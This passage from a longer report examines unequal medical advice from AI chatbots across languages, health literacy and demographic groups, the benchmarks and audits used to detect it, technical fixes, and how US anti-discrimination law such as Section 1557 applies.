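None of these experiments tested medical advice. A model that rates a speaker less favourably may still recognise a stroke, because the symptoms leave little room for judgement. Dialect seems more likely to matter where the advice depends on the patient's perceived credibility, as with pain or a request for a stronger drug. In the audits of pain treatment, the patient's stated race and name had almost no effect, but Hofmann's results are a reason not to assume the same of dialect.

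### Languages other than English

The language of a prompt can affect a model's advice even when the model understands the symptoms. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on the two-week headache case from the income and sex audits, 30 times in each of six languages. Wong then added a sentence in each language saying that the patient was in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended an emergency department.

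| Language of the message | No location given | Patient said to be in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the illness about equally severe in every language, from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits, such as seeing a clinic doctor first in Japan. Two further tests support this. Emergency referrals fell to 7% when an English message placed the patient in Tokyo, and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. When the model translated the Japanese message into English before judging it, referrals rose from zero to 37%, so the model had understood the symptoms.

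Inferring a person's country from their language can give the right answer for someone writing Japanese in Tokyo and the wrong one for someone writing Hindi in San Francisco. As with the ZIP codes, the model's explanations never mentioned location. US rules require hospitals and other covered entities to have a human check machine translations of critical text, but even a perfect translation would not correct a wrongly inferred country.

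Language can't matter only as a clue to location, though, because stating the location did not make the rates equal. Among patients said to be in the United States, the model sent 97% of those writing in Chinese to an emergency department, compared with 40% of those writing in English. Perhaps the added sentence made the mismatch between language and country more prominent, and the model treated it as a sign of poor access to care. Wong suggests that developers state the patient's country in the model's instructions or have the assistant ask for it. That would prevent some wrong guesses, but judging by the table, it could replace under-referral with over-referral.

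The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms. Neither native speakers nor clinicians checked the messages, and Wong had no clinicians' judgements of which advice was right.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 60 low-risk health questions to five models in English and Chinese, with many variations in wording. An automated judge scored how much useful medical information each answer left out. In matched comparisons, four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave more informative answers to Chinese questions than to English ones. The fifth, Llama 3.3, did worse in Chinese.

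This result may not extend to languages with less written text for models to learn from. Wong cites earlier research in which models scored lower on tests in languages other than English, and safety training was less reliable in languages with little training data. Neither Wong's test nor *MIRA* included such a language. Chinese is among the best-represented languages online, so a good result in Chinese is weak evidence of how an assistant would answer a question in Hausa or Quechua.

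### Health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. A national assessment of US adults, cited by Hua and colleagues, rated only 12% as proficient and 36% as basic or below. Low health literacy, though not itself a protected characteristic, is more common among people with less schooling, older people and people still learning the local language. An assistant that works best for people who already know medical terms will therefore tend to widen existing gaps.

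*MIRA* measured part of this effect. Half of its questions used correct medical terms and clear structure, and the other half asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language. All five models left out more when the question suggested low health literacy. The missing content was explanation, warning signs or concrete next steps. This is hard for a patient to notice because the models never refused to answer, and the answers in a checked sample of 230 contained no factual errors.

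Wording that suggested low health literacy consistently worsened the score, but only by 0.12 on a five-point scale, while the best and worst models differed by almost 0.8. Informality alone made no difference to how much the answers left out, so the models seem to have responded to missing medical vocabulary and structure. Xu and colleagues marked answers down only for losing content, not for using plain words. When they told the models to keep the medical content constant and adapt only the language, Claude's and Qwen's answers improved, but DeepSeek's left out slightly more.

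Chatbot answers can also be too hard for patients to read. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, asked about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure. All four chatbots' answers exceeded the study's sixth-grade reading limit. A patient with low health literacy can therefore get an answer that is both incomplete and too difficult.

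One common response is to teach patients to write better questions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that this is hardest for people with cognitive difficulties or no access to training in AI. Teaching people when not to rely on a chatbot may be more practical. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, ran a randomised trial among Australian adults without a university education. People who saw a short animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk problems than people who saw a set of images (2.42 against 2.69 out of 5). The trial measured intentions, which may differ from what people do when they are ill.

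### Symptoms disclosed in stages

A patient may not know which facts matter. Someone who writes only "I feel dizzy" might have skipped lunch or might be having a stroke, and an assistant can find out by asking. CARE-BENCH, a triage test by Hua and colleagues, tests whether models ask. Its 500 cases reveal a patient's symptoms in up to three stages, and the right response at each stage is one of four: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit or recommend urgent care.

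When the patient had not yet given enough information, only 19% of responses across 11 models began by asking for more. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit straight away. In one example, ChatGPT answered the message about dizziness with self-care advice, then gave a long list of emergency signs, and asked its questions only at the end.

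On the public part of the test, the models chose the right action 46.5% of the time across all stages and 59.2% of the time once the patient had disclosed everything. They got every stage of a case right only 22% of the time. Part of the improvement is because fewer of the final stages call for a question. Hua and colleagues cut responses off at about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those given without the extra instruction. Some questions may therefore have come too late to count.

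When an assistant fails to ask about symptoms, it does the most harm to patients who leave out the most. A patient who knows that weakness on one side is a warning sign will probably mention it in the first message, while someone who doesn't know may need the assistant to ask. However, CARE-BENCH does not compare patients by literacy, and its messages are probably clearer than many that real patients write.

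Bean, Mahdi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants for the general public. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, subtle changes in how a problem was described could dramatically change a chatbot's response, and Mahdi said the reason is unknown. The researchers concluded that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care.

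### Whether less fluent users lose more

The experiments with altered messages suggest that less fluent users get worse answers, but in nearly all of them a researcher or a model wrote the messages. *SymptomAI* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it tested a symptom-checking assistant on real users and asked them to rate their own literacy. Diagnoses were slightly more accurate for people who felt confident finding health information online, but confidence in understanding medical information made no difference. These results are mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of their own literacy, and those who struggle most with reading are unlikely to join such a study.

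There appears to be no trial designed to measure whether people with limited fluency or literacy gain less from an assistant than other people do. Such a trial would need to compare what each group does with and without the assistant, because less accurate answers don't necessarily mean a smaller benefit. In an invented example, fluent users choose the right level of care 60% of the time on their own and 70% with an assistant, while less fluent users go from 35% to 55%. The assistant is less accurate for the less fluent users, but it helps them twice as much. It could also help them less than fluent users, if they can't follow the answer or the assistant never asks about a symptom they left out.

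## Testing for unfairness and reducing it

A developer or hospital can test an assistant for unequal advice before any patient uses it. One method is a counterfactual audit, in which researchers change a detail about the patient, such as sex, and compare the answers. This catches only unfairness that depends on the detail they change. If the assistant gives everyone who asks about incontinence an answer that covers only women who have given birth, the audit will find no difference, even though the answer does not help women who have not given birth, or men.

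### EquityMedQA

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) also set out to catch this kind of failure. The team, mostly from Google, worked with health equity experts and physicians to define six forms of bias. An answer can be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, stereotype them, omit causes of poor health outside their control, accept a prejudiced assumption in the question, or make some people less likely to get care or information.

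The team also assembled EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 examples in seven sets. The questions are adversarial, meaning they are designed to provoke a biased answer. Some contain a prejudiced premise, some concern health disparities in the United States, and one set covers tropical diseases. Two sets consist of paired questions that differ in one detail, such as the patient's race, income or location. A language model generated about 80% of the collection.

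Raters used one scoring guide for single answers, another for comparing two answers to the same question, and a third for paired questions. For paired questions, they also judged whether the ideal answers would differ, so they could accept differences that were justified.

The raters made 17,099 judgements, mainly of answers by Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model at the time. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. On the hand-written pairs, these experts reported bias in 18.3% of cases, while physicians reported it in 12.7%. These rates are a poor guide to how often patients encounter bias, because few patients write questions designed to provoke it.

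The results also depended on who rated the answers. On a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported it more often than either group, and younger people more often than older ones. A hospital that asks only its own doctors to check an assistant may therefore miss problems that patients would notice. But more reports don't necessarily mean better detection, because, as Pfohl and colleagues point out, people without medical training may flag an answer out of caution.

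The results were less encouraging when the team tested Med-PaLM 2 for known errors, using the nine questions about race from Omiye and colleagues. The model repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged the answer. Most raters also passed answers that recommended race-adjusted formulas for kidney function. Checking answers against a list of specific false claims would probably catch such errors better than asking raters whether an answer seems biased.

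Later researchers have extended the paired design by using questions with known correct answers. Young and Matthews describe one such test, FairMedQA, with 4,806 question pairs built from 801 cases. Across 12 models, accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. This approach avoids disagreement between raters, but it can't detect when a correct answer also stereotypes the patient.

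### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's main health test is HealthBench, in which physicians write criteria for a good response to each conversation and a language model awards points. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* says that OpenAI's health evaluations cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and appropriate referral to medical care, but it does not list equal treatment.

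A developer could use HealthBench to test fairness by comparing scores across groups of patients, but they would need to know which groups its conversations represent. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, notes that OpenAI has not reported how many of HealthBench's conversations are in each language, or how many involve professionals rather than the public. *ClinConsensus* reports that 1,496 of its own 2,500 cases are for professionals.

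A model can perform much worse for one group of patients with little effect on its overall score. The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores of 58.3 out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not break them down by race, sex, income or language. If 10% of the conversations came from people with limited English and a model scored 15 points lower on those, its overall score would fall by only 1.5 points, about the same as the difference between the two models.

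OpenAI now considers HealthBench close to its noise ceiling, the point at which differences in score mostly reflect flaws in the test. It recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. That test consists of 525 queries from clinicians, so a better score is only indirect evidence that a model gives patients better advice.

Other tests have not filled the gap. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project to evaluate medical AI for a wide range of health needs, began with 388 candidate benchmarks. After checking their quality and running eight of them on the same eight models, the project kept four public benchmarks and added one of its own. None of the five is mainly about helping patients or the public. The project dropped HealthBench because the models' scores on it were too similar.

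*InclusionMed* breaks down performance by medical specialty and type of task, but not by patient group. Its tasks also come from a narrow range of places. The researchers could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

### Changing the user's name

OpenAI has a separate method for measuring how fairly a chatbot treats the person using it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's models answer them again for users with different names.

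GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs without being told which name had received which answer. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and if so, which pairing would do so. In early trials, when the researchers told it which group had received each answer, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype.

Because answers also vary by chance, the final measure is a net rate:

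H = average over messages of [P(answers fit the stereotype) − P(answers fit it in reverse)]

Suppose the man's answer mentions heart disease and the woman's mentions stress in 6% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 5%. The net rate is 1%. If the name had no effect, the two patterns would be equally common, so the net rate would be zero.

The study covered 1.1 million messages and 66 kinds of task, including identifying symptoms and giving medical advice. In a random sample of conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. Rates for race were generally lower, but GPT-4o was less reliable at judging racial stereotypes. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White users, and only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White users.

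Eloundou and colleagues also found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, including their accuracy. This is only mildly reassuring about health advice, because the quality check used a random sample of all conversations. A difference in how often the model misses heart attacks could fail to show up in an average that includes computer code and cover letters.

The most important finding for assistants with memory is that stereotype rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT got the user's name from Memory, which it builds up from conversations, as when it got the name from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. One possible reason is that OpenAI's software described the profile to the model as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Developers therefore need to test the memory system as well as the model.

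The same method could test other stored details. A developer could replay a message about chest pain with "has no insurance" or "has been treated for depression" in memory and see whether the advice changes. Any consistent difference in advice between names is suspect because a name has almost no medical relevance, but a history of depression can be relevant, so clinicians would have to judge which changes are warranted.

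Replaying a message under another name keeps the original writer's spelling, dialect and choice of topic, so the method can't detect the problems with informal or less fluent writing. The study also covered only English. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that many users don't share a name and that other information probably affects fairness too.

OpenAI still uses a version of this test. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes more than 600 prompts in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. The company chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, and it divides the result by 10 to estimate the rate of bias in ordinary use. The published score combines all the topics and compares only male with female names, so it can't show whether medical advice differs by sex or race.

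The GPT-6 Astra card gives separate safety results for users under 18. These measure whether the model applies stricter rules to teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders, which is a deliberate difference in treatment. They don't show whether teenagers get medical advice as accurate as adults do.

Outside audits of pain treatment and of the two-week headache case provide some evidence about Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but they tested the models without the memory and linked records that a health product may add.

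### Testing the version patients will use

A hospital can't assume that a developer's results apply to the assistant it installs, because the settings and instructions may differ. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration in use, with several names for each group and a measured noise floor.

An audit has to measure its noise floor on the same kind of decision it tests for bias. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical assistant changed its answer to an identical question in 2.2% of repeats for decisions about intensive care, but in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. A hospital that measured noise only on intensive care decisions could mistake ordinary variation in the controlled-drug decisions for bias.

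The format of a model's answer can matter as much as the patient's identity. Young and Matthews also cite a test of hiring, lending and medical triage that changed only people's names. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, but switching between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as changing the names did. A hospital should therefore test an assistant in the same answer format it will use to give advice.

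### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

If a test finds a problem, the easiest fixes change what goes into the model or how it responds. Telling the model to ignore income, rewriting messages as clinical cases and having it reason step by step each narrowed a gap in the experiments described earlier, but none reliably closed it. Step-by-step reasoning also makes answers slower and more expensive.

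Telling a model to ignore certain details is not enough to prevent unfairness. In their audit of children's triage, Aljohani and colleagues gave the models a list of details to disregard, but one large version of MedGemma still changed its urgency rating in 41% of comparisons. The researchers did not test the models without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

An instruction can also exclude relevant information. The list included psychiatric history, recent hospital stays and safety at home, all of which can affect how soon a patient needs care. The prompt made an exception for details that directly change the urgency, but the model had to identify when it applied.

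Masking deletes identifying details before the message reaches the model, rather than relying on the model to ignore them. This works for details that appear only as labels, such as a name in a stored profile, but it is much less effective when the wording itself reveals identity. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine open models could still detect demographic identity from the wording of résumés after identifying details were removed.

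Masking also removes warranted differences if it deletes age, sex, pregnancy or ancestry. A safer version would hide names and street addresses, which seldom matter medically, but keep facts about the patient's body. It would also keep the country, which the assistant needs to give the right emergency number.

Follow-up questions give the assistant information that it might otherwise guess from a proxy. But they lengthen the conversation, which could delay care in an emergency. They can also create new inequality if the assistant asks fluent writers more of them or asks only some groups about drug use. Few tests could detect this, because only 79 of the 388 benchmarks that *InclusionMed* considered involved more than one round of conversation.

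### Repairs that change the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 245 expert-written triage cases and 117,247 generated ones, which they paired with urgency levels that nurses had assigned. They used QLoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added numbers, so a hospital can fine-tune a model on modest hardware. This training reduced changes in urgency from 16.0% of comparisons to 5.3%.

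A model could achieve a low figure by ignoring everything the researchers added to a case. To check for this, Aljohani and colleagues added real danger signs. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, up from 86% before fine-tuning.

However, some of the differences that disappeared may have been warranted. Adding a concern about the child's safety at home raised the urgency in 33% of cases before fine-tuning, but in fewer than 4% afterwards. Such a concern doesn't make an illness more severe, but it may be a good reason for staff to see the child sooner.

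At least one problem got worse after fine-tuning. Adding that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend lowered the urgency in 7.1% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.5% afterwards. An overall stability figure would not show this, so developers should check the effect of each detail separately after a repair.

The fine-tuned model was also stable on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases. These may overlap with the expert-written training cases, which were in the same style and also numbered 245. If they do, the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar cases. Nurses' judgements are also an imperfect standard, since US studies have found differences in triage by race, sex, language and insurance. A model can learn those errors and still give the same answer when an auditor changes the race label.

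Contrastive training works on the model's internal representation of a case, the set of numbers into which it converts the text. EquityGuard, a system that Aljohani and colleagues describe, uses this approach for matching patients to clinical trials and for answering medical questions. In a common form of contrastive training, the developer minimises:

Loss = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ) ) ]

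Here x is a case, x⁺ is the same case with a different identity, and each x⁻ is a medically different case. The function s measures how similar two representations are, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the x⁻ cases closest to x. Minimising the loss moves the representation of x closer to that of x⁺ and away from those of the x⁻ cases.

Whether the method preserves warranted differences depends on which cases the developer pairs. If x is a woman with a headache and x⁺ is the same woman late in pregnancy, training teaches the model to treat them alike, which would be dangerous. Clinicians therefore need to review the pairs before training begins.

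Companies that build large models can also reduce bias in the later stages of training, when they reward better answers. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after this training on 19 sets of messages, including requests about symptoms and medical advice. Harmful gender stereotypes were about a fifth as common afterwards, but the study did not measure medical errors. Training that discourages differences between groups can also suppress useful ones, as Wang and colleagues found with common methods of reducing bias.

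A model may also have seen too few examples of how some groups describe illness, a problem that more representative data addresses. The evidence that this would make triage fairer is indirect. In Aljohani's audit, extra training on medical text did not consistently make models more stable, so adding more medical text is not enough by itself.

More records won't reduce unfairness if they only reflect doctors' past referral decisions. Better data requires independent diagnoses or later outcomes, which are expensive to collect and involve gathering more sensitive information from the groups the data is supposed to help.

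### Monitoring after release

An assistant can become less fair after release if its developer updates the model or changes how its memory works. The developer can check for this by rerunning a fixed set of paired cases after every update, which requires no data about real patients. It can also replay recent messages under different names, as Eloundou and colleagues did.

Replaying real messages reduces privacy, because people's health questions become test material. OpenAI removed identifying details, used only conversations it had permission to use, and had a language model read them. Human raters saw only conversations from public datasets. Even so, a message about a rare disease may identify its writer without a name. The private messages came from paying subscribers, who may not be typical of users of the free version.

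Neither method can show whether an assistant misses more emergencies among Black patients than White patients. That requires knowing the patients' race and what was actually wrong with them, and most consumer products don't collect race. Collecting it would allow a proper check, but would also create a sensitive record that could leak or influence the advice.

The most direct option is for a company to ask users their race. It could make answering voluntary, use the answers only for fairness testing, and store them where the assistant can't read them. But users who distrust the company may decline, and their experience may differ from that of users who answer.

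Another option is to estimate race from surnames and home areas, as US regulators and health insurers have done:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

This avoids asking anyone, but it creates guesses about people's race without their agreement, and the mistakes make real gaps look smaller. With two groups, if the mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the advice:

observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

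Here a and b are the shares of people placed in each group who really belong to it. Suppose the assistant misses 15% of emergencies in one group and 10% in the other, and a is 80% and b is 90%. The company would observe a gap of 3.5 percentage points instead of the true gap of 5.

Hospitals are better placed to test for unfairness, because their records often include both race and the eventual diagnosis. They could compare the assistant's advice with what happened to each patient and report only totals for each group. Patients may not expect their records to be used this way, and totals for very small groups can still identify individuals. Withholding those totals protects privacy but leaves out results for the groups about which least is known.

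A consumer company could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share their race, their conversations and their later diagnoses. Only people who have consented would lose privacy, and the company can include people whom other tests miss, such as those with limited English. But this approach is slow and expensive because emergencies are rare. If one conversation in 100 involves an emergency, a company needs about 100,000 conversations from a group to observe 1,000 emergencies.

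## What anti-discrimination law forbids and whom it binds

A patient who gets worse advice than someone else may have a legal claim, depending on who offers the assistant, which trait led to the worse advice and where the patient lives. Some claims also depend on whether anyone intended the difference.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Suppose two men send a hospital's chatbot the same description of crushing chest pain, except that one says he is Black and the other says he is White. It is disparate treatment if the chatbot, because of their race, tells the White man to call an ambulance and the Black man to book an appointment.

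Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group. Suppose the chatbot doesn't use information about who is writing but is worse at recognising emergencies in messages with unusual grammar. It misses 15% of emergencies among people born abroad, many of whom write in a second language, and 10% among everyone else. A claim of disparate impact doesn't require proof that anyone intended this gap. The hospital can usually defend itself by showing that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, but that defence may fail if the hospital could have achieved the same purpose with less harm.

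A counterfactual audit can produce evidence of disparate treatment, but disparate impact usually becomes visible only when someone compares error rates across groups.

US courts generally require proof of intent for disparate treatment by race, and it is unclear how this applies to a language model. A hospital that instructs its assistant to treat Black patients as less urgent intends to discriminate, but a hospital that buys a model with a bias learned from its training text never chose to treat anyone differently. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will harm a group is not enough to prove intent, and that the decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of that harm. A patient could reply that an audit proves race itself changed the advice, and that nobody has to show hostility when race is one of the reasons for a decision.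 No US court appears to have decided between these arguments in a case about a chatbot's decision.

### Section 1557 and its rule on decision support tools

The main US law on discrimination in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. It bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The grounds it covers, and the means of enforcing them, come from four older laws: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour and national origin), Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 (sex), Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 (disability) and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 (age).

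The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces Section 1557 through its Office for Civil Rights and wrote the current rule in 2024. The rule is published as *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. It binds covered entities, meaning any "recipient of Federal financial assistance", HHS itself, and any "entity established under title I of the ACA", chiefly the marketplaces where people buy subsidised insurance.

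One part of the rule, 45 CFR 92.210, concerns patient care decision support tools, defined as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses "to support clinical decision-making in its health programs or activities". Both AI systems and paper flowcharts can meet this definition.

A covered entity must not discriminate through its use of such a tool. It must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Covered entities had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the last two duties.

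The preamble to HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) lists what officials might consider when judging an organisation's efforts to identify tools: its size and resources, whether it had customised the tool, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department would probably have to do more than a small practice. A hospital that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model has customised it, so officials may expect more of that hospital.

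HHS did not prescribe a particular way to reduce risk. A hospital that still used the race-adjusted kidney formula could, for instance, switch to the newer one. Officials described race as a highly suspect input but accepted that a hospital might justify using age by showing that it was clinically relevant, which is close to the idea of a warranted difference.

The rule does little to help patients discover discrimination. Commenters asked HHS to make covered entities tell patients about the tools they use and the data behind them. HHS declined because of the cost and because tools change often, though it called disclosure a best practice. It also chose not to require covered entities to collect demographic data. A woman who uses a hospital's assistant sees only her own conversation, so she is unlikely to find out that a man with the same symptoms got different advice.

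### The same assistant from a hospital and from a company

Suppose a hospital that takes Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, puts an AI assistant on its website. The company that built the assistant also sells it directly to the public and receives no federal health funding. A woman describes crushing chest pain, and the assistant tells her to rest, but it tells men who write the same message to call an ambulance.

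If she used the hospital's version, Section 1557 applies. Medicare payments make the hospital a recipient of federal assistance, and because health care is its main business, the rule covers all its operations, including the website. She can file a grievance with the hospital, which must have a procedure for this if it employs at least 15 people. She can complain to the Office for Civil Rights, which can require changes and ultimately seek to cut off federal funding. She can also sue, although the Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that patients can't recover damages for emotional distress in such cases.

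HHS held each covered entity, such as a hospital, responsible for its own compliance, even when it uses a tool as the developer intended. Some commenters wanted a safe harbour for such use, but HHS did not create one.

If she used the company's version, she has no claim against the company under Section 1557, even if it gave her an identical answer. Coverage depends on who receives federal money, not on how risky the advice is. Medical device, AI and consumer-protection rules may apply to the company. The gap is large because the most widely used assistants come from technology companies.

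It is not always obvious whether a company receives federal assistance. Grants count, but ordinary government purchases do not, so a company doesn't become a covered entity just by selling software to a federal agency. An insurer that receives federal subsidies for its members' premiums is covered, so an AI assistant it offers them would be too. Since 2024, HHS has also counted payments under Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services.

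Section 1557 is more likely to cover Amazon's Health AI than ChatGPT, because the One Medical clinics behind Amazon's assistant treat Medicare patients. If a corporate group argued that its assistant belonged to a legally separate business, HHS could examine how far the businesses share ownership, management and control, and whether the group had separated them to avoid civil-rights law.

### Whether a patient's message is an input variable

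HHS seems to have written the duty to identify tools mainly with formulas and risk scores in mind. Anyone reading the old kidney formula could see that race was an input. A chatbot has only a text box, where patients may or may not mention their race.

On a narrow reading of the tool rule, a chatbot's text box doesn't "measure" race, so a hospital has no duty to identify the chatbot. On a broader reading, the duty applies because a message that states the patient's race gives the model a "factor" that can affect its answer, just as a field on a form would. HHS discussed AI at length in the rule's preamble but did not address chatbots or free text, so the preamble doesn't settle which reading is correct.

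The broader reading makes more sense of the rule. Under the narrow reading, a hospital would have to examine a simple calculator with a box for sex but not a language model that can respond to any mention of sex. A court might still prefer the narrow reading because "input variables" is a technical phrase with a fairly clear meaning. Little doubt remains if the assistant also reads medical records, which usually have separate fields for age and sex.

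Many details can act as proxies for a protected characteristic by indirectly revealing it, so HHS does not require covered entities to identify every tool that uses them. A hospital, for example, need not identify an assistant merely because it might respond to names, dialect or postcodes. But discrimination through proxies is still illegal, and HHS advises caution with tools known to use them.

If a hospital knows or should know that a tool could lead to discrimination, HHS expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer which inputs the tool uses. HHS said a covered entity might learn of a problem from medical journals or reliable news reports, among other sources. A hospital that adopts a model after published audits have found large differences by sex could therefore have difficulty arguing that it did not know of the problem.

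### Whether a patient's own choice is clinical decision-making

The tool rule applies only to support for "clinical decision-making". A doctor's use of an AI system to choose a treatment clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the rule covers a patient's use of one at home to decide whether to go to hospital, because there may be no clinician involved.

HHS gave some support to the view that the rule covers a hospital assistant that tells a patient to go to an emergency department. The uses HHS listed include screening, diagnosis, assessing health status and recommending care, and such an assistant does the last two. Some commenters worried that the rule would miss autonomous AI products, and HHS replied that it covers autonomous tools as well as those that assist a covered entity's decisions.

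The counterargument is that HHS mostly described decisions by hospitals, clinicians and insurers, and excluded tools for scheduling, billing and other administrative work unrelated to clinical decisions. The tool rule probably covers an assistant that decides how soon a patient needs an appointment, but probably not one that only books appointments. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that explains what cholesterol is.

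Both doubts matter less than they seem to, because Section 1557's general ban on discrimination applies to everything a hospital does. A separate ban covers telehealth, which HHS defines broadly enough to include online health education for patients. A hospital therefore can't lawfully give Black patients worse advice through a chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't meet the definition of a tool. But in that case the hospital might avoid the duty to look for the problem before a patient complains.

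### Machine translation and accessible technology

Covered entities must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care, and language help must be free, accurate and timely. Under 45 CFR 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex or technical. Medical advice often meets at least one of these conditions.

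A commenter gave HHS an example of how a translation error could cause harm. On a state health department's website, the statement that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required" was translated into Spanish as "is not necessary". A reader could take the Spanish version as medical advice rather than a statement about the law.

The rule fits conversations poorly. A hospital can have a translator check a translated leaflet before publishing it, but not every chatbot reply before a patient with chest pain reads it. HHS made some allowance for emergencies. An ambulance worker with no other language help, for example, may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The rule also defines machine translation as translation between languages, and a model that writes its answer directly in Spanish may not be translating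 anything. HHS did not discuss that possibility.

Even if the review requirement doesn't apply, the hospital still has to provide meaningful access. It could have translators approve emergency warnings in advance, use them word for word, and offer an interpreter or a bilingual nurse for more complicated questions.

45 CFR 92.204 requires covered entities to make health programmes offered through websites, apps and other technology accessible to disabled people. A blind patient should be able to use a hospital's assistant with a screen reader, and a deaf patient should not have to rely on a voice-only version. Covered entities need not make changes that would cause undue financial and administrative burdens or fundamentally alter the programme, but they must still do whatever else they can to give disabled people the benefit of the service.

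In May, HHS (2026) gave organisations that receive its funding, including hospitals, another year to meet the detailed standards for websites and mobile apps under Section 504. Those with at least 15 employees now have until May 2027 instead of May 2026. The general duty to make services accessible still applies.

### Gender identity after *Tennessee v. Kennedy*

The 2024 rule defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal district court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions to the extent that they included gender identity in that definition. In a notice issued on 1 June 2026, HHS said it could not investigate or enforce compliance with those provisions but would continue to enforce the rest of the rule. The online regulations still included the words "gender identity" in July 2026, so a patient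 who looked up the rule could easily believe that the protection still applied.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant gives a man worse advice about a broken wrist after he mentions that he is transgender. He can no longer rely on the gender-identity provisions of the federal rule under Section 1557. He might argue in court that the statute itself forbids this as sex discrimination, or he might use state law, since the federal rule leaves stronger state protections in place.

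HHS has since narrowed another possible route with a final rule, issued by early November 2026, on disability discrimination and gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity differs from their sex at birth. The National Women's Law Center, which led a coalition of 149 organisations earlier in the year, criticised the rule in *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026).

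### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Until July 2026, HHS's Title VI regulations banned running a programme in ways that had the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Patients could not sue over such effects, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The government could still investigate and threaten to withdraw funding.

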